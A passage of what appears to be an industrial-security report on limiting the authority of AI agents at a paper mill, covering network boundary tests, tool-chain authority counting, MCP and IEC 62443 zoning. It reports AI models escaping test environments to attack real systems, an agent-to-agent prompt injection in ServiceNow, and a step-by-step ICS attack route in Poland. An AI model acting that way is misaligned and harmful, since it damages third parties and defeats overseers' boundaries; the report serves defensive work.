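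*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that all the industrial security leaders who answered the question in the 2026 SANS survey believed their plants would keep running through a complete failure of IT. Of these leaders, 38% expected to run indefinitely with the plant cut off from the office, and 62% expected to run for a time on manual controls. But only 15% of the practitioners thought their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know.

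The group of leaders was smaller than the main sample, so the percentages are less reliable. The lack of testing is the more serious finding, with just 14% of the leaders reporting routine technical tests. Plant managers and front-line staff would have to run the process by hand, but the leaders said only 58% of their OT tabletop exercises required these employees to take part, compared with 83% for the office IT security team.

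### Poland: from a wind farm into a heating plant

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The farms kept generating electricity but lost contact with the grid operators. Each had a combined firewall and VPN device that let users log in with only a password, and many of the controllers behind it still had their factory-set passwords. Several farms had divided their networks into segments, but this gave little protection because the attackers had taken over the devices that enforced the segments.

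The same morning, a turbine stopped at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Contractors were working there, and the plant first put the stoppage down to a mistake by their engineers. More than three months of analysis led to a different explanation, which CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* sets out step by step:

1. The attackers entered a wind farm's network through its VPN.
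2. There they logged in to a mobile router that connected the farm's substation to the grid operator.
3. The router gave them access to a private mobile network, which the operator used to communicate with many sites.
4. On 18 December they began searching that network and found a controller at the heating plant. It still had its factory-set administrator password.
5. They went through this controller into the plant's control network and explored it for a week.
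6. On 29 December they stopped three Siemens PLCs and set passwords to prevent staff from restarting them. The turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

Operators restored the controllers from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route.

The boundaries that people had thought about mostly worked. The attackers twice tried and failed to log in to the heating plant's own firewall, but by then they were already behind it. The grid operator required all its communication with the substation's controller to use a serial link, a simple connection that is hard to misuse, and the wind farm complied. But nobody had set requirements for the router's administration page, and the router had a second cable to the farm's network.

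The word "private" probably made the main weakness easy to miss. The mobile network was closed to the public, but its settings allowed any device on it to contact any other, so devices at an unrelated wind farm could contact those at the heating plant. CERT Polska found that this configuration is common among Polish users of private mobile networks, and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises owners who cannot check the security of such a network to trust it no more than they trust the internet. The mill should apply that advice to the gateway on its feedwater pump.

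### Is the Purdue model obsolete?

Incidents like these have led some engineers to conclude that the Purdue model no longer describes real plants. Their best argument is that the model assumes data and commands move between neighbouring levels, but cloud services, mobile gateways and aggregators connect the bottom of a plant directly to the outside. People who trust the model then guard the line between Levels 3 and 4 and overlook a modem at Level 1. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues say the model's strict boundaries are hard to maintain in interconnected grids, but they still accept it as a baseline.

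Defenders of the model reply that a boundary can be worth having even if an intruder gets past it. In its discussion of the 2026 Dragos report, SANS says that the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in networks with a defensible architecture. It attributes the difference to structure, not to tools or staffing. SANS gives no figures and does not name the Purdue model. Plants with well-structured networks may also be better run in other ways. But the mechanism is plausible, because each extra barrier slows an intruder and adds another chance that somebody will notice a failed login.

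The Polish heating plant fits both arguments. As the critics would expect, a diagram drawn by level would probably not have shown a link from a small controller to a distant wind farm. That controller could also reach the plant's supervisory system and the PLCs for its main equipment. If engineers had put the controller in its own zone and allowed only the messages the grid operator needed, the attackers would probably not have got past it.

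The model is therefore still a sound way to design a network, because it prompts engineers to ask why a Level 1 device should communicate with anything beyond its neighbours, but it is a poor guide to how an existing network is actually connected. The critics' argument matters more for placing AI, because the published placement rule uses a system's level as a stand-in for its distance from the process. The mill can keep using the levels to assign duties, but it should rely only on testing to establish that two levels are separate.

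### AI models that left their test environments

AI developers have made the same mistake with their own boundaries. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

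The error resembles the one in the Polish mobile network. In both cases, people believed an environment was closed, wrote instructions on that basis, and found the open connection only after something had used it. Anthropic specialises in AI and was running these tests to learn what its models could do, but it still made this error, so a paper mill has no reason to expect that its own isolation will be right the first time.

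Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, blamed the models' behavior as well as the configuration. It judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. An agent at the mill might similarly treat a live controller as a training copy if its instructions describe the plant as a simulation.

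Telling the agent the truth may not be enough either. In a separate test in July 2026, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access on, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less often. These were security tests with some safeguards turned off, so the rates do not carry over to maintenance work, but the results are a good reason not to count a sentence in an agent's instructions as a boundary.

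### How far the history applies to agents

People will probably treat the boundaries around agents as they treated plant boundaries during convergence. Each connection that weakened a plant's boundary had a practical purpose, such as saving a supplier a journey or getting readings to an analyst sooner. People will have similar reasons to connect agents, because an agent becomes more useful with every system it can read or change. If the mill's maintenance agent saves time with the fault log, somebody will soon propose connecting it to the spare parts system, then to the live pump data, and later perhaps to the engineering workstation. An office agent could end up able to control the boiler without anyone having decided that it should.

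An agent would find the same openings as the intruders in these incidents, including shared passwords, stored logins and unlisted gateways. It would also start from inside the office with a valid account, possibly one borrowed from an employee, whereas the intruders in Poland first had to break in.

The comparison is weaker on motive. Triton's developers and the attackers in Poland were trying to get past barriers, while an agent that drafts work orders has no such aim and will usually stop at a refused login or report it. The Anthropic incidents show that an agent may sometimes look for another way around a barrier, but they came from tests in which breaking into systems was the task. The surveys count attacks by people, so the 34% in the SANS survey does not estimate the chance that an agent would cross a boundary. Laboratory tests, such as the one by the US contractor Booz Allen in October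 2026, are a useful supplement, but a laboratory network seldom contains the forgotten modems and old passwords of a working plant.

Agents are more worrying than the older cases because they can act faster. The attackers in Poland took eleven days to get from first searching the mobile network to stopping the turbine, which gave defenders time to notice them, although nobody did. Software that tries every available connection could find an opening in minutes. An agent that can write code or edit firewall rules could also create a new connection, whereas in the older cases people had built the connections years before.

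In other respects the mill has more control over an agent than over an intruder. It decides which accounts the agent gets, can record everything the agent does, and can switch it off. It can also test the agent on a copy of the network before giving it access to the real one. These advantages depend on an accurate list of connections, which most of the owners in the incidents above did not have.

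So the mill should treat the history as strong evidence that its boundaries have gaps, though it is only weak evidence of how often an agent would use them. This justifies testing the boundaries before any agent goes live, because a test takes a few days of work and a gap could give an office agent class 4 authority over the boiler.

### Checks to run

Engineers should run the network tests during a planned outage or on spare equipment, because unexpected traffic can make an old controller stop responding. They also need written permission from any other company whose network or equipment a test could touch.

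| Boundary | Test | Result that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram and plant | Walk through the plant and list every device with a modem, a SIM card, a wireless link or a second network cable | A device or link is missing from the diagram |
| Internet and plant | Look up the mill's public addresses in an internet scanning service, and ask every supplier which addresses and VPNs it uses | Any controller or operator screen appears, or a supplier cannot answer |
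| Private mobile network and plant | Put a test device on the network and try to contact the mill's gateway | The gateway answers a device that it has no reason to communicate with |
| Office and plant | From an ordinary office computer, try to open a connection to each PLC; Siemens S7 controllers listen on TCP port 102 | Any PLC answers |
| Logins | Try a test office account on plant servers, and check for factory-set passwords, stored logins and remote access without a second factor | The office account works, or any of the other three turns up |
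| Control and safety | From a control-room computer, try to reach the safety system's workstation and controllers; inspect the key switches | A connection opens that the design does not require, or a key is in the programming position |
| Dependence on the office | Disconnect the office network for a shift, with the usual operators in charge | Production stops for a reason that nobody had predicted |
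| AI system and everything else | From the AI system's own server and with its own account, try to contact a harmless test machine in each zone and one on the internet | The system reaches a machine that its job does not require |

The last test has to use the AI system's real account, because an administrator's laptop may have different permissions. It should also happen before anyone gives the system a task, since the testers at Anthropic found out their connection was open from what the models did with it.

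The mill should also try one forbidden connection and see whether anybody notices. In Poland, the attackers erased or damaged several devices that held records of their activity, and staff at the heating plant unknowingly deleted more records when they reset the PLCs. The mill therefore needs to copy its logs to a separate machine that neither the controllers nor the AI system can alter.

A passed test shows only that the boundary held on the day of the test. The mill should repeat the tests in the relevant rows whenever a contractor installs equipment, a supplier changes its remote access or an AI system gets a new account or tool. If a test is too risky to run, the engineers should assume that the boundary is open and rate the AI system by what it could do on the other side.

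## Count the authority an agent gains from its tools

A network test shows which machines an agent can contact, but not what those machines do with the data it sends. The mill's maintenance agent may be unable to connect to any PLC and still change a PLC's program, because other software that can connect to the PLC acts on what the agent writes. To find such cases, engineers have to work out the agent's reachable authority, which is the highest authority class it can exercise through any chain of tools, accounts, other agents or code it writes.

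### The procedure

1. List every tool the agent can call, every account it can use, every other agent it can give work to, and every place where code it writes could run.
2. For each item, ask what else it can cause to happen. Draw an arrow from the cause to the effect, add the effect to the list, and continue until nothing new appears.
3. Stop at each gate. An action waiting there counts as class 2.
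4. Give everything the agent can reach an authority class, and take the highest.

Let R be the set of effects that the agent can reach without passing a gate, and let c(x) be the authority class of effect x. The reachable authority is the maximum of c(x) over R, but it is at least 2 if some path ends at a gate. The procedure uses the maximum because the agent needs only one ungated path to cause an effect.

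Step 2 is the hardest, since people tend to draw only the arrows that somebody approved. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) says that "a permission names an interface; an effect names a consequence". A permission to create tickets names the ticket system, but its consequences depend on who or what reads the tickets.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two graphs, one of who holds authority and who passed it on, and one of where information comes from and where it can go. The mill needs the arrows from both, because a program that acts on text gives some of its power to whoever writes the text, even if nobody meant to delegate anything.

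### From a maintenance ticket to the boiler's controller

Suppose the maintenance agent can file tickets as well as draft work orders. Years ago, when only people could file tickets, an engineer wrote a script so that the night shift could restore a controller's program without calling anyone out. When a ticket in the right category names a controller and a backup file, the script loads that file into that controller.

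| From | To | Why there is an arrow | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent on an office server (Level 4) | Ticket system | The agent's account can create and edit tickets | None |
| Ticket system | Scheduled script | The script checks for new tickets every ten minutes | None |
| Scheduled script | Engineering workstation | The script runs there under an engineer's account | None |
| Engineering workstation | Boiler PLC | The workstation has the programming software and the password | None |

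The agent runs at Level 4 and has class 4 authority because a ticket it files can replace the boiler's control program. The agent could do this without an attacker's involvement. It might read in the fault log that a controller had lost its settings, and file a ticket in the category that seemed to fit best. If the ticket named an old backup, the script would undo every correction engineers had made to the program since that backup. If the workstation can also program the burner safety controller through the same script, the agent has class 5 authority.

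The network tests would probably miss this path. The workstation fetches the tickets itself, so a firewall that blocks every connection from the office into the plant would still let them through.

The mill could require an engineer to approve each ticket before the script runs, which would lower the agent to class 2. This works only if the agent cannot give the approval itself. If the approval is a box on the ticket and the agent's account can edit tickets, the agent can tick the box and the script can run without an engineer's approval.

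An agent can also stay in the same class after engineers cut a link, because a second path remains. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system that withdraws permissions link by link. In that system, access to a shared agent continues as long as at least one independent path remains valid. Similarly, at the mill, if the agent can also write to a folder from which the workstation loads programs automatically, approving tickets does not change its class. Engineers therefore have to repeat the whole count after they cut a link.

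Reachable authority measures the most an agent could do, however unlikely it is to do it, so an agent can reach class 4 even though it may never file a ticket in that category. This need not put almost everything in an office in class 4, because an arrow should describe only something that happens without anyone's agreement. If a clerk phoned an engineer to ask for a new boiler program, the engineer would ask why, so the engineer is a gate. If many office accounts still reach class 4, the plant has a serious weakness whether or not it uses AI, because anyone with a stolen office password has the same authority. The mill can use the count to decide where it needs gates, and estimates of likelihood to decide which to build first.

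### The confused deputy

Security specialists call a program like the ticket script a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer rights can misuse. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the output file, the compiler overwrote it.

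The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. The mill's script likewise became dangerous when the agent received a ticket account, although nobody had changed the script.

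The joint agent guidance applies the idea to agents with an invented scenario. An organisation uses an agent to manage purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action came from a trusted account. At the mill, the log would show an engineer's account loading a program, which is routine.

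A review of the low-risk tool alone would have found little wrong with it, because the danger came from the agent reading the tool's output and acting on it. Surapani and colleagues say more generally that a tool is both something an agent needs permission to use and a possible source of untrusted text.

Hardy proposed passing a specific right along with each request. The customer would give the compiler the right to write to one file, and the compiler would use only that right when writing the customer's output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends something similar for agents, with permissions that narrow at each step of delegation. If the mill's script used the rights of whoever filed the ticket instead of the engineer's, the agent's ticket would fail.

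### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. In MCP, the application that contains the language model is the host, and a program that offers it tools is a server (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). The server sends the host a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the server carries out the action, and the model reads the result. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026).

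A standard connection makes tools easy to add, but it leaves most of the protection to whoever builds the host and the server. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), says that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "should" is a recommendation, so the mill cannot rely on human approval until it has checked that its own software enforces it. The specification also allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so an agent could gain a new tool after the review without anyone at the mill installing anything.

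Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the label doesn't restrict what the tool does. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete files anyway. The protocol's maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing (running software in a closed environment) for anything that needs a guarantee. They add that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) similarly points out that servers can check each tool separately and still allow unsafe behaviour when one tool uses another's output.

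An MCP server can also become a confused deputy. It holds the passwords for the databases and equipment behind it. Those systems receive only the server's identity, not the requesting agent's identity or its reason for the request, as *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains. If the mill's maintenance agent and its boiler engineers shared one server, a PLC could not tell their commands apart, so the server would have to check each caller's rights.

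The US National Security Agency's security sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) outlines gaps that users must address before they can rely on MCP in security-critical environments, which surely include boiler houses.

### IndustriConnect and its write guards

Most PLCs do not support MCP, so an adapter has to translate. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents prototype adapters for ten industrial protocols and tests the adapters for three of them: Modbus, which reads and writes numbered registers in a device; MQTT, which passes messages through a central broker; and OPC UA, which lets software browse a structured list of plant data. The Modbus adapter alone gives an agent 17 tools.

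The adapters include write guards. A setting turns writing on or off, and the Modbus adapter rejects any number outside 0 to 65,535, the range a 16-bit register can hold. When the adapter refuses a write, it returns an error in a fixed format so the agent can tell what went wrong.

Xavier and colleagues ran 870 tests with 2,820 tool calls:

| Type of test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tasks, such as writing a value and reading it back | 480 | All succeeded |
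| Deliberate faults, such as writing 70,000 to a register | 210 | The adapters returned a proper error every time |
| Stress, such as simultaneous requests or a restart during a task | 120 | One of the 12 scenarios never succeeded |
| Recovery after a restart | 60 | All three adapters could reconnect |

In the scenario that never succeeded, the MQTT adapter did not reconnect within one second of a broker restart. It did reconnect in the recovery tests, which allowed three seconds. Engineers can fix this small fault by changing a setting.

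The larger limitation is that no language model took part, so the tests provide no evidence about whether an agent would choose the right command. The researchers fixed the sequence of tool calls in advance and ran everything on one computer, against simulated devices. The tests are good evidence that the adapters translate commands correctly, and the researchers claim little more than that.

The guards cannot check this either. Suppose a register at the mill holds the boiler's pressure setpoint in hundredths of a bar, and the normal value is 4,000, or 40 bar. The range check would reject 70,000 because it does not fit in the register, but it would accept 6,000, or 60 bar. It also does not account for how fast the value is changing, whether a technician is working on the boiler, or whether the agent has misread the fault log. Because the allowed range reflects the register's capacity rather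 than the boiler's operating limits, an agent with writing turned on has class 4 authority unless something else limits it.

The on/off setting is a useful barrier as long as the agent cannot change it. An agent that can also edit files and restart programs on the adapter's computer may be able to turn writing on. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that every call has the same privileges, that the adapters keep no audit log, and that planted text could trigger unintended writes. They recommend permissions for each tool, logging, and human approval of safety-critical writes.

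*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes stricter guards on an agent for a real air-handling plant at a research institute, where every setpoint change goes through a single write path. The software checks whether the agent may change that setpoint, whether the value is in the permitted range, and whether a person has recently written to the plant. It then limits the size of each step, the total change per hour and overall, and the time between changes. An agent confined to this path has class 3 authority. These checks would catch a jump from 40 to 60 bar, but not a small change that is within the limits and wrong for the current conditions.

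### Does the middleware preserve existing interlocks?

Some trade articles suggest that MCP makes such worries unnecessary. The summary of Control Design's *What is model context protocol?* says agents "cannot bypass the MCP middleware", so engineers can keep their interlocks and check each command before the PLC carries it out. The body of the article says only that the PLC "can have" safety checks.

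The claim is partly right. An interlock in a PLC's program keeps running whether a command comes from an operator's screen or an MCP server. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests agents on real PLCs, notes that control logic may overwrite a value the controller has accepted. If the boiler's logic caps the pressure setpoint at 42 bar, an agent that sets it to 60 may have no effect.

But MCP does not create that cap. Engineers often design checks around the mistakes they expect operators to make, and an operator's screen may already reject a value of 60. An adapter that writes straight to the register bypasses those checks. The mill would have to find out which of its limits are in the PLC and which are only in the operators' software.

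An interlock protects the boiler only if the agent cannot change it. Some PLCs keep alarm and trip limits in ordinary registers, next to the setpoints. An agent that can write to all of them could raise the trip limit before raising the pressure. Control Design's account of the process raises a similar problem. It says the MCP server translates a request into PLC logic, which a compiler then turns into machine code. Taken literally, this means the agent changes the control program, which contains the interlocks. Reading or writing a register does not normally require new logic or a compiler.

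The middleware also doesn't stop an agent from using another route. If the agent has a tool that runs commands on a computer in the plant network, it can send Modbus messages without the adapter. An MCP server could even provide that tool. The mill should therefore count an interlock as protection only after engineers have confirmed that it exists in the controller or a separate safety system, that it covers the values an agent could send, and that no path in the graph leads to its settings.

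### How an agent's authority grows

The simplest way for an agent to gain authority is for somebody to give it a tool that writes when it could previously only read. *How are AI Agents used?*, a study of 177,436 published MCP tools by the UK AI Security Institute, found that the share of downloads going to tools for taking action, rather than reading or analysing, rose from about a quarter to 65% in 16 months. Most of the downloads were for software development, so the figures do not describe factories. But Atlassian, whose products include ticketing software, reports that nearly a third of the calls to its own MCP tools write something, so an agent that files tickets, like the one at the mill, is not unusual.

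An agent can also gain authority from the person using it. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* describes an engineer who asks an AI tool to make a laptop run faster. The tool deletes large, unused files, including production records on a shared plant drive that the engineer had opened in a remote session. The example is invented, but software that runs in a person's session can usually do what that person can do. If a boiler engineer at the mill installed such a tool on the laptop used to program PLCs, the tool would have class 4 authority without any review, because nobody had asked for permission. The mill's list therefore has to start with the AI tools actually installed on its workstations. ISAGCA's *7 Practical Steps to Secure Multi-AI Deployments for IoT and ICS/SCADA* also advises plants to keep MCP servers off unprotected operator workstations.

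An agent gains authority when it can ask a more powerful agent for help. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated this in ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for tickets. One agent could read and categorise tickets, another could change records, and the platform's protection against planted instructions was on throughout. Costello used an account with few rights to put instructions in a ticket. When an administrator asked the first agent to deal with that ticket, it recruited the second, which copied confidential text from another ticket into one that Costello's account could read.

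ServiceNow had grouped the agents into one team and let them find each other by default, often without administrators noticing. The company told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it benefits from the attention, but a count of reachable authority would have revealed the same problem, because the ticket-reading agent could do everything its teammate could by working through it.

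Planted text gives an outsider a way to use the arrows already in the graph, usually without adding any. Anyone who can write something the agent reads may be able to use the agent's reachable authority, so a contractor with access to the mill's fault log might in effect hold class 4 authority over the boiler. Planted text can also be in the descriptions that suppliers write for their tools, because models read those as well as logs and tickets.

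Code can extend an agent's authority long after the agent has finished its work. The agents on the Shenzhen sorting bench wrote programs that ran on a separate controller. The graph's arrow runs from the agent to everything its code can touch, even if the code first runs months later, when the agent is switched off. An engineer who reviews the code and can reject it is a gate, if they understand it well enough to find a mistake. Agents also help write tools for other agents. AISI detected AI assistance in 55% of the MCP servers created in January 2026, up from 6% a year earlier.

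### Why reviews fall behind

Suppose the mill eventually has 5 agents and 12 tools. Each agent might use every tool, which gives up to 5 × 12 = 60 links, and might delegate to the other four agents, which gives up to 5 × 4 = 20 more. Doubling the number of agents and tools raises the maximum from 80 links to 330 (240 tool links and 90 delegation links). These totals leave out tools that trigger other tools, as the ticket system does. Twelve tools could have up to 12 × 11 = 132 such links.

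Real systems will have fewer links, but reviewing them one at a time still misses their combined effect. For example, the purchasing, scheduling, quality and energy agents might all be able to pass work to the maintenance agent. If somebody then gives the maintenance agent a tool that writes boiler setpoints without limits, all five agents will have class 4 authority, even though the request form describes only one agent and one tool. The people responsible for the purchasing agent may never hear about the change.

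A short program can follow every arrow in a graph of this size in well under a second. Keeping the list accurate is harder, because different departments own the agents, the scripts and the accounts. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and giving every delegation an expiry date. They also warn about software that checks permissions only at start-up. If the mill withdraws a permission in the registry, an agent that started earlier may still be using it.

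The supply of tools adds to the pressure, because an employee who wants an agent to do one more thing can probably find a tool for it the same afternoon, while a proper review takes days. In May 2026, the AI company Cohere (2026) collected 696,291 tools from public listings of MCP servers. This is almost four times AISI's count, but the two studies used different methods, so the difference does not measure growth.

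### When to count again

The mill should recount after any of these changes:

| Change | What to look for |
|---|---|
| An agent gets a tool, or an MCP server changes its tools | New write functions, and every agent that can delegate to this one |
| An account gets a new role or permission | Agents, scripts and AI tools that use the account |
| Someone adds an agent, or puts agents in the same team | Delegation that the software allows by default |
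| Someone writes or changes a script | Tickets, files or messages from an agent that the script acts on |
| A workstation or server gets a new connection | Controllers and safety systems that it can now reach |
| Staff install code that an agent wrote | Everything the code can read or change |
| Someone removes or automates an approval | Paths that used to stop at that gate |
| An agent starts reading a new source of text | Outsiders who can write to that source |
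| The supplier changes the model behind an agent | Arrows that engineers left out because the old model could not use them |

The last row is needed because a new model can change the count even if it has the same tools and accounts as the old one. In practice, engineers don't draw arrows for paths that seem too difficult. An older model might have been unable to operate the PLC programming software with a mouse and keyboard, so nobody drew an arrow from the agent's remote desktop to the boiler. A newer model may be able to operate it easily.

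Models also differ in how they use the authority they have. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that six of the 11 agents tested in 544 scenarios chose a tool with more privileges than the task needed in over 30% of cases. A model that tends to choose powerful tools is more likely to use a path that its predecessor didn't use. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise testing agents under changes in tools, models and access. To do this, the mill needs notice before the supplier installs a new model version, so the purchase contract should require it.

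This list will miss some changes, especially those that don't involve AI. An engineer who gives an old script access to one more controller has no obvious reason to think of an agent in the maintenance office. The mill should therefore also recount on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, starting from the accounts and scripts that exist at the time instead of the previous graph.

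## Draw the zone and write the rules for each conduit

Counting an agent's reachable authority shows what it could do to the boiler. To reduce that authority, the mill's engineers have to decide where each AI system runs and which messages may pass between it and the process. IEC 62443-3-2, the risk-assessment part of the ISA/IEC 62443 series, gives a procedure for both decisions (IEC, 2020). It is written for industrial control systems in general, so the engineers have to work out what an AI system changes at each step.

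### The risk assessment in seven steps

1. Define the system and list its access points. The engineers draw a boundary around the equipment and record every way in. An agent adds entrances that a network diagram leaves out, such as the fault log that contractors write in and the channel through which the supplier replaces the model.
2. Assess the worst case. At this stage, assessors assume that an attack will succeed and ask only how bad the result could be, as ISAGCA's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2* explains. For an AI system, the answer depends on its reachable authority, whatever its job is. While the maintenance agent can file the ticket that reloads a PLC, its worst case is a boiler accident.
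3. Divide the system into zones and conduits. Business systems must be in different zones from control systems. The standard also recommends separate zones for safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through outside networks. An engineer's laptop with an AI assistant is a temporary device, and a model in a supplier's data centre connects through an outside network. If the mill cannot separate its safety equipment, it should treat the whole zone as safety-related, including any AI server there.
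4. Compare the worst case with the risk the mill tolerates. If the worst case exceeds it, the mill must do a detailed assessment. A predictor that can only miss a pump warning might not need one, but a system in class 3 or above almost certainly will.
5. Assess the risk in detail. For each zone and conduit, the engineers consider threats, weaknesses, consequences and likelihood, and set a target security level. They then take existing protections into account and add more if the remaining risk is too high. AI adds threats that involve no attacker. CISA and ASD's ACSC mention models that become less accurate as the process changes, and false alarms that distract operators.
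6. Document the requirements and assumptions. For an AI system, these should include the model version, its tools and accounts, and every gate that the assessment relies on.
7. Obtain approval from the managers responsible for the process. The specialists who run the assessment usually have no authority to accept a risk. The boiler's manager should therefore sign for the maintenance agent, even if the IT department owns it.

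Step 5 takes the most work. ISAGCA describes assessments in which plant staff had to review more than 300 possible attack routes, and recommends starting with six broad categories: social engineering, supply chain, communications, physical security, software and hardware. Attacks on AI fit these categories. For example, text planted in a fault log is social engineering aimed at a model, a tampered model is a supply-chain attack, and false sensor readings are an attack on communications.

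Specialists disagree about how to treat the likelihood of an attack because records of past incidents are poor. Some assume every attack will succeed, so they rank risks by consequence alone. Others estimate likelihood cautiously from the skill and access an attack requires. The first approach does not count measures that only make an attack less likely, such as a second login factor, but it favours protections that work whatever the agent does, such as a pressure relief valve.

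The mill could use both approaches for its agent. It should assume that planted instructions will succeed, since anyone who can write in the log can keep trying. It can estimate how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes from experience, for example by counting the work orders that supervisors reject.

### Target security levels and the seven requirements

A target security level describes the kind of attacker that a zone or conduit should withstand. It is unrelated to the Purdue levels. ISAGCA's *OT Security Dozen Part 3* summarises the four levels:

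- **Security level 1:** attackers with no particular target
- **Security level 2:** activists and hobbyists
- **Security level 3:** professional hackers
- **Security level 4:** nation states

Engineers compare the target with the level the zone achieves. The scale fits agents imperfectly because it ranks attackers by skill, but an agent already has a valid account and may do harm by mistake. The mill can still use the scale by asking who could write text that the agent reads. The difference between levels 2 and 3 is also becoming less reliable as AI reduces the skill an attacker needs.

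The target can be one number or a separate number for each of the standard's seven foundational requirements. The questions in the table are this report's examples.

| Foundational requirement | Question about an AI system at the mill |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Does the maintenance agent have its own account, or does it borrow an engineer's? |
| Use control | May the learned controller change the air supply but not the fuel? |
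| System integrity | Would anyone notice if somebody replaced the model? |
| Data confidentiality | Do boiler drawings leave the mill in questions to a language model? |
| Restricted data flow | Can the agent's server contact a PLC at all? |
| Timely response to events | Does anyone see the commands that the conduit refuses? |
| Resource availability | Could an agent stuck in a loop overload a controller with requests? |

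Use control and restricted data flow matter most for an AI system that acts. Use control limits which commands a known user may give, and restricted data flow limits what may cross between zones. A firewall that lets only the learned controller's server contact the boiler's PLC restricts data flow, but the same connection can carry either a request to read the steam pressure or a command to change it.

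Medam and Quinelato (2026) point out in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* that an identity check at the boundary cannot tell these apart. They write that "an admitted session is not yet an authorized command". ISAGCA adds that restricted data flow is the only one of the seven requirements that applies to a reference network architecture, so the mill could have an excellent network diagram and still lack use control.

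### Inside, beside or outside the process zone

The mill can put an AI system in the same zone as the boiler's controllers, in a zone of its own, or outside the plant with access only to exported data.

| | Inside the process zone | In its own zone | Outside, on exported data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Shortest | Longer by the time the conduit's checks take | Depends on how often the plant exports data |
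| Exposure | An intruder on the AI server is next to the PLCs | An intruder must also get through the conduit | No route back to the plant, but operating data leaves it |
| Upkeep | Each update is a change to the boiler's zone and may need an outage | A firewall and a list of rules to maintain | Little work in the plant; the supplier can update freely |
| Example | Anomaly detector inside the PLC | Learned controller, pump predictor | Maintenance agent, energy study |

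The main problem with the first option is that conduit rules don't cover messages that stay within a zone. Medam and Quinelato acknowledge this gap in their example, where a proxy checks suppliers' commands to a PLC but commands from a workstation in the PLC's zone bypass it. A learned controller installed beside the boiler's PLC could also send it unchecked commands unless the PLC limited them. The AI server would also have to meet the zone's security requirements, which is hard if the agent needs the internet to reach its language model.

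The best default for AI that sends anything to the process is a zone of its own. The extra delay seldom matters at Levels 2 and 3, where learned controllers sit in the default table. ISAGCA similarly recommends putting servers that communicate with the cloud in a separate part of the buffer network between plant and office, and giving them access to only a few named systems in the plant.

The third option is the safest for the process, provided the export really is one-way and no person or script acts on the output without checking it. The maintenance agent on its office server nominally met the first condition but failed the second because of the ticket script.

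### One-way export and brokers

Once the AI system has a zone, the engineers choose a pattern for its conduit. The four patterns below give the AI system increasing authority.

| Conduit pattern | What the AI system can send towards the process | Authority class |
|---|---|---|
| One-way export | Nothing | 0, or 1 if staff read its advice |
| Broker | Requests for data, which stop at the broker | 0, or 1 if staff read its advice |
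| Return path with a checker | Requests for changes, which the checker can refuse | 2 |
| Reviewed script | The name of a script and its inputs | 3 or higher, depending on the script |

NAMUR, a Germany-based association of companies that use automation in the process industry, has published a design for the first pattern as part of its NAMUR Open Architecture. NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021) describes three zones: core process control, monitoring and optimisation on site, and monitoring and optimisation elsewhere. A security gateway sends data out of the core with no return path. How secure the gateway is depends on how engineers build it. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues warn in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* (2026) that strict one-way flow is difficult to enforce with a common software method in which devices publish data for others to receive.

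One-way export also prevents an AI system from requesting anything. If the maintenance agent needs finer vibration data to diagnose a fault, an engineer has to change the export first.

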